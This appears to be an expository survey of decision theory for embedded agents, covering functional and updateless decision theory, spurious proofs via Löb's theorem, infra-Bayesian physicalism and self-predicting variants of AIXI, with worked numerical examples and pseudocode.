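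In a variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if she predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing it. EDT now takes both boxes, as CDT does, because an agent that can see the million learns nothing more about it from its own act. FDT's formula doesn't condition on what the agent sees. A policy of one-boxing only if the million is there wins 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 on average, while always taking both boxes wins $11,000. MacDermott and colleagues call a theory *updateless* if it selects the rule without conditioning on observations.

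This variant also shows why a prediction should depend on the agent's rule rather than its act. An agent could follow the rule of one-boxing only when the million is missing. If the predictor tried to predict the act, this agent would prove her wrong every time, so she couldn't be 99% accurate. Predicting how the agent would respond to a full box avoids the contradiction.

Intervening on the rule isn't always enough to reproduce FDT. In the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, two agents run identical source code and can't communicate. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Intervening on one agent's rule could mean physically changing how the code works in that agent alone. The twin then stays the same, so defecting earns $1,000 more than cooperating. It could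 also mean changing what the code does wherever it runs. The twin then changes too, so cooperating earns $999,000 more than defecting. MacDermott and colleagues call the second reading *logical* causation, and FDT relies on it.

Combining three ways of calculating expected utility with the choice of whether to be updateless gives six theories:

| Theory | Operation | Newcomb | Both boxes transparent | Twin |
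|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Condition on the act | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Intervene on the act | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Intervene on the act, logically | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Condition on the rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Intervene on the rule, physically | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Intervene on the rule, logically | One box | One box | Cooperate |

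The theories also need different evidence. For EDT, observing what similar agents do and win is enough. For CDT, an experimenter can assign acts at random, as long as the predictor can't foresee the assignments. For updateless CDT, the experimenter can assign rules at random. FDT requires knowing the effects of logical interventions, and MacDermott and colleagues admit that nobody can yet say how to discover these, even in principle. They suggest updateless EDT as an adequate substitute, since it avoids this problem and its recommendations seem to differ from FDT's only in cases that philosophers consider questionably defined, such as the smoking lesion.

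### Predictors that don't respond to the policy

Whether the policy-level calculation favours one box depends on how the predictor works. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, imagines that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, and that the predictor knows only the agent's nationality. Even if this predictor were 99% accurate, changing one Scot's policy would not change the prediction. The graph would have no arrow from that person's policy to the prediction, so two-boxing would be better by $1,000 at the policy level too.

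MacAskill thinks this is a serious problem for FDT, because most ways of predicting people don't involve running or representing their decision procedure. Abram Demski, a defender of this family of theories, suggested to him that FDT agents could two-box when facing such predictions. MacAskill replied that the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on the predictor's method.

Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that a predictor using present-day technology could exploit statistical patterns well enough for EDT and CDT to disagree, and that agents facing such a predictor should take both boxes. Neal thinks near-perfect accuracy would require simulating the agent's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, agents can't tell whether they are the real person or the simulated one.

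Neal concludes that even CDT favours one box if the agent might be a simulation. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be simulated or real and, if simulated, cares about what the real person wins. If it is simulated, one-boxing puts the million in the box. If it is real, one-boxing loses $1,000. The average gain from one-boxing is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. CDT therefore gives the same answer as FDT while intervening only on acts. But the argument wouldn't persuade an agent who, if simulated, would care only about its own fate.

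MacAskill also objects that no sharp line separates a predictor from a statistical regularity. If a physical process fills the boxes and someone gradually makes it more like a predictor, an FDT agent must at some point switch from taking two boxes to taking one. The objection seems weaker if dependence comes in degrees. With these prizes, one-boxing becomes the better policy once it raises the chance of a full box by more than 0.1 percentage points, and close to that threshold the choice hardly matters.

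A more basic difficulty is saying what the dependence consists of. MacAskill compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that adds a minus sign to every positive answer and removes it from every negative one. The two calculators compute different functions if the foreigners read the minus sign as we do, but the same function if they use it to mark positive numbers. MacAskill concludes that there is no objective fact about whether a predictor is running an agent's algorithm, and therefore no objective fact about what FDT recommends.

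### Supposing that a function has a different output

Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that the theory centrally relies on supposing something mathematically false. A fixed function has only one output for a given input, so asking what would happen if it had another is like asking what would happen if 7 were an even number. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood. If FDT agents reasoned this way, they could conclude both that two-boxing would leave the opaque box empty and that it would leave the box full.

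Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no account of how to reason from such suppositions. Schwarz suggests supposing instead that "I am the kind of agent who one-boxes", which is an ordinary possibility. In a comment on MacAskill's critique, Demski likewise says that in a game with one player and known probabilities, agents can compare policies by the expected utility each had at the start, without supposing anything impossible. He adds that other theories also face trouble when the agent is a program that can prove too much about its own actions, a problem discussed in the next section.

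### Following a good policy to a bad outcome

Another objection applies even if these suppositions make sense. MacAskill describes an agent who must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100, and the left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A predictor, who is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases, left the bomb because she predicted that the agent would go right. Nobody else is left in the universe, so the choice can't affect anyone's later behaviour. FDT recommends going left, because an agent with that policy would almost certainly have found no bomb and saved $100. MacAskill thinks this is absurd, since the agent can see the bomb.

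Demski defends going left. Before the prediction, a policy of going left carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of death, and a policy of going right costs $100 for certain. Left is the better policy if burning to death is less bad than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. MacAskill replies that people shouldn't rely on outdated probabilities. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but then learned that they prefer hummus should choose hummus. Demski agrees that they should choose hummus, because the best policy from the start was to choose whichever sandwich they turned out to prefer.

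That answers the sandwich example but not the bomb example. A policy can respond to new information, but that doesn't settle whether outcomes the agent now knows didn't happen should count in the policy's favour. The bomb example is also ambiguous, as another commenter pointed out. If the predictor simulated the agent seeing no bomb, an agent who sees one knows that the predictor made a mistake, and can go right without giving up a policy of going left when there is no bomb.

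### Whether FDT agents do better

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for functional decision theory (FDT) is that agents who follow it get more of what they want. Schwarz replies that this depends on which agents are compared. If two agents face boxes with the same contents, the one who takes both always gets $1,000 more than the one who takes only one. FDT agents do better on average in many such problems only because they more often find a full box. Schwarz accepts that this average favours them when agents are purely selfish, but he doesn't think it is the right test of a rational choice.

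Schwarz also describes a case in which agents who follow FDT do worse. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, he probably wouldn't exist, and he would rather exist and be miserable. So FDT leads him to have children, and he is miserable. One commenter objected that if every generation were certain to choose alike, the case would require an endless line of fathers. Schwarz answered that he meant only a reliable correlation, which doesn't require one.

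Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, proposes comparing decision theories by how a population would fare if someone intervened, for instance through education, to make everyone in it follow a given theory. This test explicitly compares policies, but a defender of CDT can deny that the result settles which act is rational for one person whose boxes are already full or empty.

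MacAskill argues that causal decision theorists can evaluate acts and dispositions separately. They can say that defecting is the right act in a prisoner's dilemma, while being a cooperative person is the right disposition to have if others can detect it. Schwarz adds that agents can get many of the same benefits by having different desires. For example, someone too proud to pay a blackmailer is an unattractive target, even if they always choose the act whose consequences they consider best.

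The rival theories agree more than their verdicts suggest. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a CDT agent would gladly bind itself to one-boxing before the predictor made her prediction, because that would cause her to fill the box. Likewise, on any of these theories, an engineer who builds an agent before the predictor examines it can treat the agent's policy as a decision variable. The two sides disagree about an agent that never bound itself and now stands in front of the boxes. FDT's defenders think this agent should still choose as if it were setting its policy, but FDT's critics think only the act is left to choose.

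## Finding where an agent's output enters a world program

In a causal graph, the agent's act or decision rule already has its own node. Updateless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory, was developed around a harder kind of model, in which the world is a computer program and the agent is another program somewhere inside it. The *world program*, U(), returns the agent's utility, and the agent program, A(), returns an action. Neither takes any input, and the agent can read the code of both.

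In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Slepnev (2010) writes Newcomb's problem in this form. In the version below, 1 means taking only the opaque box and 2 means taking both.

```
def U():
    opaque = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0
    transparent = 1000 if A() == 2 else 0
    return opaque + transparent
```

The first call to A() is the prediction and the second is the actual choice. Nesov (2010) points out in *Controlling Constant Programs* that a programmer could replace both calls with the agent's own code, which would leave one long program with no inputs. The program's output is as fixed as the hundredth digit of pi, and no part of the program corresponds to a square node, even though A() may look like an input that could have either value.

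According to Nesov, an agent can control a constant because it doesn't know the constant's value in advance. The agent usually can't prove that its own output, A(), equals 1, but it can make that true by returning 1. If it has already proved that A() = 1 implies U() = 1,000,000, then returning 1 also makes the world program U() return 1,000,000.

### Choosing by proof

Slepnev turns this idea into an algorithm. The agent searches in a standard system, such as Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers), for proofs of what each action implies.

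```
def A():
    for every proof up to a fixed length:
        if it proves "A() = a implies U() = u":
            record a and u
    return the recorded a with the highest u
```

In Newcomb's problem, the search goes as follows:

1. Assume that A() = 1. The opaque box then contains $1,000,000 and the agent leaves the other box, so U() = 1,000,000.
2. Assume that A() = 2. The opaque box is then empty and the agent gets $1,000 from the other, so U() = 1,000.
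3. The highest recorded utility is 1,000,000, so the agent returns 1, and U() returns 1,000,000.

Both proofs use only the code of U() and the fact that every call to A() gives the same answer, so they don't depend on how A() works.

The second proof starts from a false assumption, because this agent never returns 2. Anything follows from a falsehood, so "A() = 2 implies U() = 5,000,000" is also true. The agent would do badly if it could prove that, but Slepnev argues that it can't. If it could prove two different utilities for taking both boxes, it could combine them to prove that A() ≠ 2, and then prove that taking both boxes leads to any utility, including one above a million. It would then take both boxes, and so would have proved something false from its axioms. Each action therefore appears to have one consistent set of consequences, as long as the axioms are sound and the search is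 long enough to include these extra steps.

### The five-and-ten problem

Small changes to the search can break this protection. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate this with an agent that can take a $5 or a $10 note and cares only about money.

```
def U():
    return A()

def A():
    search for a proof that, for some x > y,
        A() = 5 implies U() = x, and A() = 10 implies U() = y
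    if the search succeeds, return 5
    otherwise, return 10
```

Here x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If the search runs for long enough, the agent finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though taking $10 leads to $10.

The reason is *Löb's theorem*, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to Peano arithmetic and stronger systems. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. With □ for "it is provable that", this is:

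□(□P → P) → □P

Let P be the statement "A() = 5 implies U() = 5, and A() = 10 implies U() = 0". The argument then has five steps:

1. Suppose that P is provable. A long enough search will find the proof.
2. P has the form that the agent is looking for, with x = 5 and y = 0, so the agent returns 5.
3. U() then returns 5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is true as well, because A() = 10 is false.
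4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's proof system can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself, so it proves this too.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. The proof is logically valid, but its conclusion, "A() = 10 implies U() = 0", is wrong about what would happen if the agent took the $10. If the agent were replaced with a program that returns 10, U() would return 10. The agent never finds this out because its belief about the $10 stops it from taking the money.

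Slepnev's original agent would avoid this problem. It would also prove that A() = 10 implies U() = 10, and the two results together would let it prove that taking the $10 leads to a fortune. But *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev 2012) shows that an agent can still fail if it relies on a separate program for its proofs. The agent in the example checks that the proof it receives is valid, then takes the action that the proof shows to be best. If the other program looks only for proofs that the $5 action is best, Löb's theorem guarantees that it will find a valid one, so the agent's check doesn't prevent the failure.

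### Repairs and their costs

One fix is to have the agent look for any proofs about the consequences of its actions, starting with the shortest. In the five-and-ten problem, the shortest proofs give the right values. But Slepnev notes that the agent may find a spurious proof first if U() performs a long calculation before paying out the $10. The proof of the right value gets longer because it must trace that calculation, while the spurious proof stays about as short as before because it doesn't need to.

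*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a harder case. Option 2 pays 5. Option 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent picks option 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that this leads to 10. Nearly all mathematicians believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so option 1 is better. But if the agent picked it, Peano arithmetic would have proved that option 1 pays 10 and could also prove that the agent picks it. Peano arithmetic would then prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem only an inconsistent system can do that. This reasoning can be formalized in Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves that picking option 1 leads to 0, and the agent picks option 2 and gets 5.

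Another repair, suggested in the discussion of Nesov's post, is the *chicken rule*, which makes the agent immediately take any action it proves it won't take. A sound proof system can then never prove that the agent won't take an action, which removes the spurious proof about the $10 note. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an agent that gets the same protection from the order of its search. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, and takes the first action that provably leads to the outcome it is considering. If it could prove that it wouldn't take some action, it could also prove that the action leads to the best outcome, and so would take it.

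Neither method can run as an ordinary program, because the agent has to check proofs of every length to be sure that no proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want a definition of the best choice, not a practical algorithm. The chicken rule doesn't help in the example about consistency, where the agent would still choose option 2.

The protection covers only an agent evaluating its own choice. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always returns "Low", in a world where High is worth 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. An outside analyst who uses their method to determine what the program should have done can prove that it never returns Medium. The analyst can therefore also prove that if it returns Medium, the outcome is worth 3, so the method may recommend Medium. They ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent, and what it would mean for the rock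 to have been able to choose High. This failure is more troubling for a modeller, who can't use proof-based control to determine whether a program is making a decision at all.

Real agents can still have these problems even though they are never certain what they will do (their hardware might fail, for example). Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent who is 95% sure of facing the five-and-ten problem can still find the spurious proof within that 95%. Uncertainty can also attach the wrong consequences to an action. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster because a damaged agent would do other harmful things too, so it may keep going left for that reason, without having learned anything about the path on the right.

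Replacing proofs with probabilities and rewarding the agent for accurate beliefs isn't enough either. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post imagines a world that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The agent is 99% sure that action 1 implies a payment of 1 and that action 2 implies a payment of 5, so it takes action 2 and gets 5. Both beliefs are then true, but the one about action 1 is true only because the agent didn't take that action. Any method that scores beliefs by whether they are true would give this agent a high score, although the agent got 995 less than it could have.

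The agent could get real evidence by occasionally taking each action at random, a method called *epsilon-exploration*. This works only if the agent can't predict when it is about to explore, and if it faces similar choices often enough to learn from them. It also teaches the agent what happens when it takes an action unexpectedly, which may differ from what happens when it takes that action as a policy. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an applicant for a security guard job is interviewed by someone who can read the applicant's source code. A single random theft might benefit the applicant because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it. But an applicant who concluded that stealing is worthwhile, and made a habit of it, would never get the job.

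A more drastic option is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces Löb's theorem to three assumptions, roughly that an agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs, knows what it believes, and believes every theorem of its logic. These assumptions make several standard logics of knowledge and belief inconsistent when sentences can refer to themselves. The paper offers two logics that avoid the problem. Any such logic must weaken at least one assumption or restrict self-reference, so the agent loses some ability to reason about its own reasoning.

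### Copies, rewritten versions and rough simulations

The five-and-ten problem is trivial for a modeller outside the world, who can replace the agent with a program that returns 10 and see what U() returns. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this is possible only because someone has already divided the world into an agent and a world with an agent-shaped hole, "which is most of the work". The division is hard to make when several parts of the world behave like the agent.

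Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs B() instead of calling A(). B() is a program by a different author that always gives the same answer as A() but has completely different code.

```
def U():
    opaque = 1000000 if B() == 1 else 0
    transparent = 1000 if A() == 2 else 0
    return opaque + transparent
```

A modeller who searches the world program for the agent's name will find one call, A(), and can test each action by replacing that call with the action's number. Taking both boxes then looks $1,000 better whatever B() returns, as in causal decision theory. But if the agent can prove that A() = B(), it can also prove that taking one box leads to $1,000,000 and taking both leads to $1,000.

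Nesov concludes that specifying where the agent's action enters a problem can be harmful. In a third version of the program, the agent's action is an explicit input, and the prediction still comes from B(). Labelling the action as an input makes it easy to forget that the prediction depends on the same choice. Nesov recommends removing the label, treating the program as a constant, and working out every dependence from the code. He calls the result *ambient control*, because the agent may affect the outcome from anywhere in the program and has to discover where. A commenter on Slepnev's post observed that even if the world program contained only rewritten versions of the agent's code, the agent could control the outcome just as well by proving that they are equivalent to its own.

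*Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* (2012) gives this task to a separate module, the Correlator, which looks for proofs that two programs are similar in structure and give the same output. The agent can't run both programs and compare the results, because its own program finishes only once it has made its decision. With a limited search, the Correlator may fail to recognise a deliberately disguised copy of the agent's program.

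Soares and Fallenstein use a blackmail case to show how proofs can replace a search for an agent's copies. A researcher has the agent's source code and a virus that would cost each of them $150 million. The researcher will release the virus only after becoming confident that the agent would pay $100 million to have it deactivated. The agent first looks for a policy that it can prove would lose nothing. It can't prove this about paying, because the researcher would foresee the payment and release the virus. It can prove it about refusing, because the copy that the researcher studies would refuse too. The agent doesn't need a list of its copies, since any proof about the outcome must already include their effects.

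### What counts as the same program

Timeless decision theory, an earlier proposal, keeps the causal graph and adds a node for the agent's computation. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, that node has an arrow to each twin's action. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky represents the decision-maker as an abstract process whose output can appear in several places. In his short summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he advises agents to choose as though they controlled that output.

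Someone still has to decide which physical objects get an arrow from that node. In a 2009 LessWrong post, "What Program Are You?", the economist Robin Hanson argued that no physical object corresponds to a unique program, because there are many ways to divide it into a program and the data it works on. At one extreme, everything runs the same program, the laws of physics, on different data, while at the other, each distinct physical state is its own program with no data. "Everything that runs my program" could therefore mean the whole universe or only the person using the phrase.

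*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) avoids some of this ambiguity by stipulating the division between code and input. An agent has source code S, receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data, and must choose an output Y. Two robots with the same code and different memories therefore run the same program on different inputs. This division is reasonable for software, whose engineers know what the code is, but less helpful for a person, whose memories and ways of thinking are physically mixed together.

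Programs can also depend on each other without being the same. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) studies programs that read each other's source code before choosing whether to cooperate. Suppose each cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other will. If "both cooperate" is provable, each program will find a proof and cooperate, so the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, and both cooperate. This works even if the two programs share little code.

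Rough simulations are harder to handle. Soares and Fallenstein describe a prisoner's dilemma in which the opponent does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If the agent treats the opponent's action as partly dependent on its own, the expected results are:

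- cooperating: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6
- defecting: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

Cooperating is better whenever the two actions match more than 75% of the time. This calculation is easy because the problem states how the opponent works. In an actual world program, the opponent might use its own crude model of the agent, and the program might contain no explicit reference to the agent's code and no figure of 80%. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent has complete control over exact copies and much less over programs that are only somewhat similar, but nobody has a rule for calculating the degree of control.

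An agent's ability to predict others also affects what it treats as fixed. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. A human who has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor writes 9, expecting it to foresee this and settle for 1. The agent simulates the human, finds a 9, and writes 1. Once it has worked out the human's number, the agent treats it as a constant, even though the human chose it by thinking about how such agents behave, and a worse predictor might have got more money.

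### Which computations a world is running

The world programs discussed so far have readable code, but a physicist's model of the universe describes particles or fields and doesn't indicate which of them are running the agent. The usual solution is to add *bridge rules* that specify which physical events are the agent's observations and how its actions affect matter. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, try to derive this information by working out which computations the universe is running.

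Their theory builds on *infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy describes in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) as a way to analyse learning when the true environment may not be among the agent's hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian can have a set of probability distributions over what might be true, whereas an ordinary Bayesian has only one. The infra-Bayesian has no view about which distribution in the set is right, and judges each policy by the worst case among them.

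A hypothesis in the theory is a joint belief about the physical state of the world and a list of what every program outputs. The central construction, the *bridge transform*, adds to this belief the set of lists that the physical state leaves open. Every list in this set must be compatible with the same physical state under the original hypothesis. If every list in the set gives the same output for a program, the universe is running that program.

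Suppose a screen shows a program's output, which is currently 7. The set excludes any list on which the program outputs 8, because that list doesn't fit the physical state, so the universe counts as running the program. If the output made no difference to anything physical, the set could include lists with different outputs for the program, and the universe need not count as running it.

The construction also handles unreliable evidence. Suppose a lamp is on 90% of the time if a program outputs 1, and 20% of the time if it outputs 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 for the lamp being on and 0.1 for its being off, a total of 0.3. Kosoy and Appel prove that the probability that the universe isn't running the program is at most the overlap, so the probability that it is running the program is at least 0.7. There is no upper limit below 1, because a closer look at the world might always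 reveal more computations.

This fails if the agent is already certain of every program's output. If a hypothesis fixes the output of 2 + 2 as 4, every list includes that output, and the universe counts as running the calculation no matter what the universe contains. The same applies to the agent's own program, so the hypothesis has to leave the agent's future actions open. The earlier agents also depended on not knowing their own actions, but Kosoy and Appel make this uncertainty part of how a hypothesis represents the world.

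The agent locates itself by working out for which histories of actions and observations the universe is running its source code. It may find no copies, one or several. If a rewritten program always gives the same output as the original under a hypothesis, physical evidence about one is also evidence about the other. The transform can also represent partial facts, such as that two programs have the same output, even when the physical state doesn't determine what that output is. That could be useful for rough simulations, but the hypothesis must already contain the right connections between programs because the transform doesn't supply them.

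The agent then compares policies, but not every run of its code counts as part of its policy. Suppose someone starts a copy with false memories of a life that no copy has lived. Under updateless decision theory, that copy's action would count as part of the agent's policy. Kosoy and Appel count it only if the universe ran the agent at each earlier point in the remembered history and the agent chose the actions it remembers. They argue that an agent can't learn from experience unless it trusts its memory. They call this definition tentative because they have proved only one result that supports it.

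The theory implies the *monotonicity principle*, that running more computations can never make things worse by the agent's standards. Because there is no upper limit, the agent can never rule out extra computations, and because it always plans for the worst case, it already accounts for any harm they could do. Suppose that an agent cares only about its own experiences, and the universe might run it in a pleasant green room, an unpleasant red room, both or neither. The agent must consider being run in both rooms at least as good as being run only in the green room, and being run in neither as the worst outcome. Many people would disagree, and Kosoy later called this the strongest objection to the theory. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) offers new definitions that remove the requirement.

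Other problems remain from the original work. Kosoy and Appel proved their results only for finite sets of programs and physical states, and hadn't yet shown that their agents learn faster than agents with bridge rules. They also left open whether there is an objective fact about which computations a universe is running. Applying the theory doesn't require knowing where the agent is, but it does require the agent's source code and the form of its observations and actions. An engineer can provide these for a program they wrote, but a biologist studying a mouse would have to decide what the mouse's program is before asking where in the world it runs.

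## Agents that predict their own actions as part of the world

Kosoy and Appel's agents still need someone to specify the form of their observations and actions. Most formal theories of agents start from such a specification, and Demski and Garrabrant criticise this by comparing two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller, so he can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures and look for the best input. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Her choice is a fact about that world, and since she will make only one choice, it isn't clear what it means for that choice to be better than the alternatives.

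Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei *dualistic*. In a dualistic theory, the modeller draws the square node, which marks the agent's decision, before the analysis begins. Some researchers have tried to avoid this step by having the agent predict its own actions the same way it predicts everything else.

### Where AIXI assumes the boundary

The standard dualistic agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as an ideal of general intelligence. At each step it outputs an action *a*, then receives an observation *o* and a reward *r* from an unknown environment.

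AIXI predicts by considering every program that could be the environment. Each program takes AIXI's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. AIXI discards the programs whose output doesn't match what has happened so far. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs count for more.

To choose, AIXI looks ahead from the current step *k* to a final step *m*, and picks the action that achieves

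max over a_k, sum over o_k and r_k, …, max over a_m, sum over o_m and r_m, of (r_k + … + r_m) × W

where W is the total weight of the programs that output this sequence of observations and rewards when given these actions.

Suppose a mouse reasons like this and has only two programs left. A 3-bit program always puts the cheese on the right, and a 5-bit program always puts it on the left. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling, so the mouse goes right. If it finds no cheese there, it discards the 3-bit program.

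Both steps assume a division between agent and environment. The choice step takes a maximum over actions but a weighted sum over observations and rewards, so someone must already have sorted the symbols into those the agent sets and those it only receives. The prediction step takes actions as inputs, so no program has to predict them. The mouse therefore updates its beliefs when it sees whether there is cheese, but not when it goes right.

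Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that such an agent assumes the environment cannot change its policy. The mouse could learn that its actions stop mattering once a trap closes, but none of its hypotheses allow the trap to change how the mouse chooses its actions.

AIXI also has no hypothesis that contains itself or another AIXI, because every environment it considers is a program and no program can carry out AIXI's calculation. So when two AIXI agents interact, nothing guarantees that their predictions of each other will become accurate.

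### One model for actions and observations

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, replace the environment program with a *universe*. This is a hypothesis that assigns probabilities to whole histories, including the agent's own actions. (They use *percept* for an observation together with its reward.) The agent averages over universes according to their current weights, and the resulting joint model has two parts:

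- The *self-model*, P(action | history), gives the probability of each action the agent might take next.
- The *environment model*, P(percept | history, action), gives the probability of each percept that might follow.

The agent updates its weights twice per step. After acting, it multiplies each universe's weight by the probability that universe gave to the action. After receiving a percept, it multiplies each weight by the probability that universe gave to the percept. It rescales the weights after each update. AIXI updates its weights only after percepts.

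To choose an action, the agent ignores the self-model and looks for the policy that does best according to the environment model. In a less demanding version, the agent plans only one or a few steps ahead and uses the self-model to predict its later actions.

An action can change the agent's predictions in two ways. Within a given universe, the percept may depend on the action, which is a causal link. The action also shifts weight towards universes in which the agent tends to act that way, which is an evidential link. An agent that used do(action) would update its weights only on percepts, so only the causal link would remain.

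Meulemans and colleagues chose conditioning, so their theory is a form of evidential decision theory. They chose it because it allows new forms of cooperation and because today's foundation models also estimate conditional probabilities, over sequences that mix their own outputs with their inputs.

### Two candidate worlds

Meulemans and colleagues give a numerical example in which only the evidential link exists. We can restate it with a mouse that lives in one of two laboratories and thinks the two are equally likely.

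| | Chance that the mouse goes right | Chance that it gets supper |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Laboratory B | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In each laboratory, supper is equally likely whichever way the mouse goes. The joint model nevertheless makes a different prediction once the mouse goes right:

1. Beforehand, the probability of supper is 0.5.
2. Going right is nine times as likely in laboratory A as in B, so the weight of A rises from 0.5 to 0.9.
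3. The probability of supper becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If the mouse goes left, the probability falls to 0.18. A dualistic mouse, which doesn't update on its own action, predicts 0.5 either way. If a crumb worth a fifth of a supper were also on the left, the dualistic mouse would go left. A mouse that does update would go right, because 0.82 is more than 0.18 + 0.2.

Giving up the crumb seems foolish, since going right does not cause supper to arrive. This is the same problem as the smoking lesion. The mouse's choice is also no evidence of which laboratory it is in, because both hypotheses describe mice that pick a direction at random, while the mouse doing this calculation would go right in either laboratory.

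Meulemans and colleagues' convergence theorem excludes hypotheses as poor as these by requiring a *grain of truth*, meaning that the agent must give some weight to the true universe, which includes an agent that reasons as it does. Its predictions then converge on the truth along the history that actually occurs. A mouse that met this condition would eventually learn how often supper comes when it goes to the right.

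The evidential link is more useful when it comes from shared code, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma. In another of Meulemans and colleagues' examples, two agents play this game repeatedly. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other agent gets 0. Each agent assigns probability α to the other having the same policy and 1 − α to the other's policy being independent. In a single round, cooperating earns 1 more than defecting if the other agent is a copy and 1 less if it isn't. An agent that cares only about the current round therefore cooperates when α is above one half.

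Suppose α, the prior probability that the other agent is a copy, is 0.4, and half of the prior weight is on policies that start by defecting. Both agents defect in the first round. A copy was certain to make the same move, while an independent agent had a 50% chance of doing so. Each agent's probability that the other is a copy therefore rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 0.57, and both cooperate from then on.

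Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent that predicts its own actions behaves exactly like a dualistic one unless its beliefs about itself are linked to its beliefs about the rest of the world. They also prove that this link always exists if the agent gives more weight to universes with shorter programs. Intuitively, this is because a world whose agents share parts takes less code to describe.

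The joint model changes the agent's beliefs more than its method of choosing. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that a dualistic agent would make the same choices if its only hypothesis about the environment were the joint agent's environment model. This difference in beliefs matters for agents that explore to reduce their uncertainty, because a dualistic agent with only one hypothesis would have no uncertainty to reduce.

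### Actions the agent never takes

An agent that predicts its own actions may become certain that it won't take one of them, and conditioning on that action is then undefined. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this by requiring a *grain of uncertainty*, which means that the joint model must give every possible history a positive probability. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to meet this requirement.

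This ensures that the conditional probability exists, but not that it is accurate. Suppose a mouse gives a weight of 0.99 to universes in which it always goes right, and 0.01 to a universe in which it goes either way at random and the floor on the left is electrified. The mouse is then certain that going left would bring a shock, so it goes right and never tests this belief. The same is true of the agent that believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and so never goes right.

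Researchers call a belief *dogmatic* if it deters an agent from taking the actions that would test it. Dualistic agents can have dogmatic beliefs too, but an agent with a joint model can also treat its own departure from its usual policy as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy in any environment, some beliefs make that policy the agent's best response. The spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem have a similar effect. Deliberate exploration can correct dogmatic beliefs, but the actions it involves can also destroy the agent.

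### What the joint model can fail to learn

Wyeth and Hutter study *joint AIXI*, which uses a standard universal predictor for the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Like AIXI, joint AIXI is uncomputable, so its own actions come from a process that isn't among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions, and ask whether the predictor can still learn how the environment responds.

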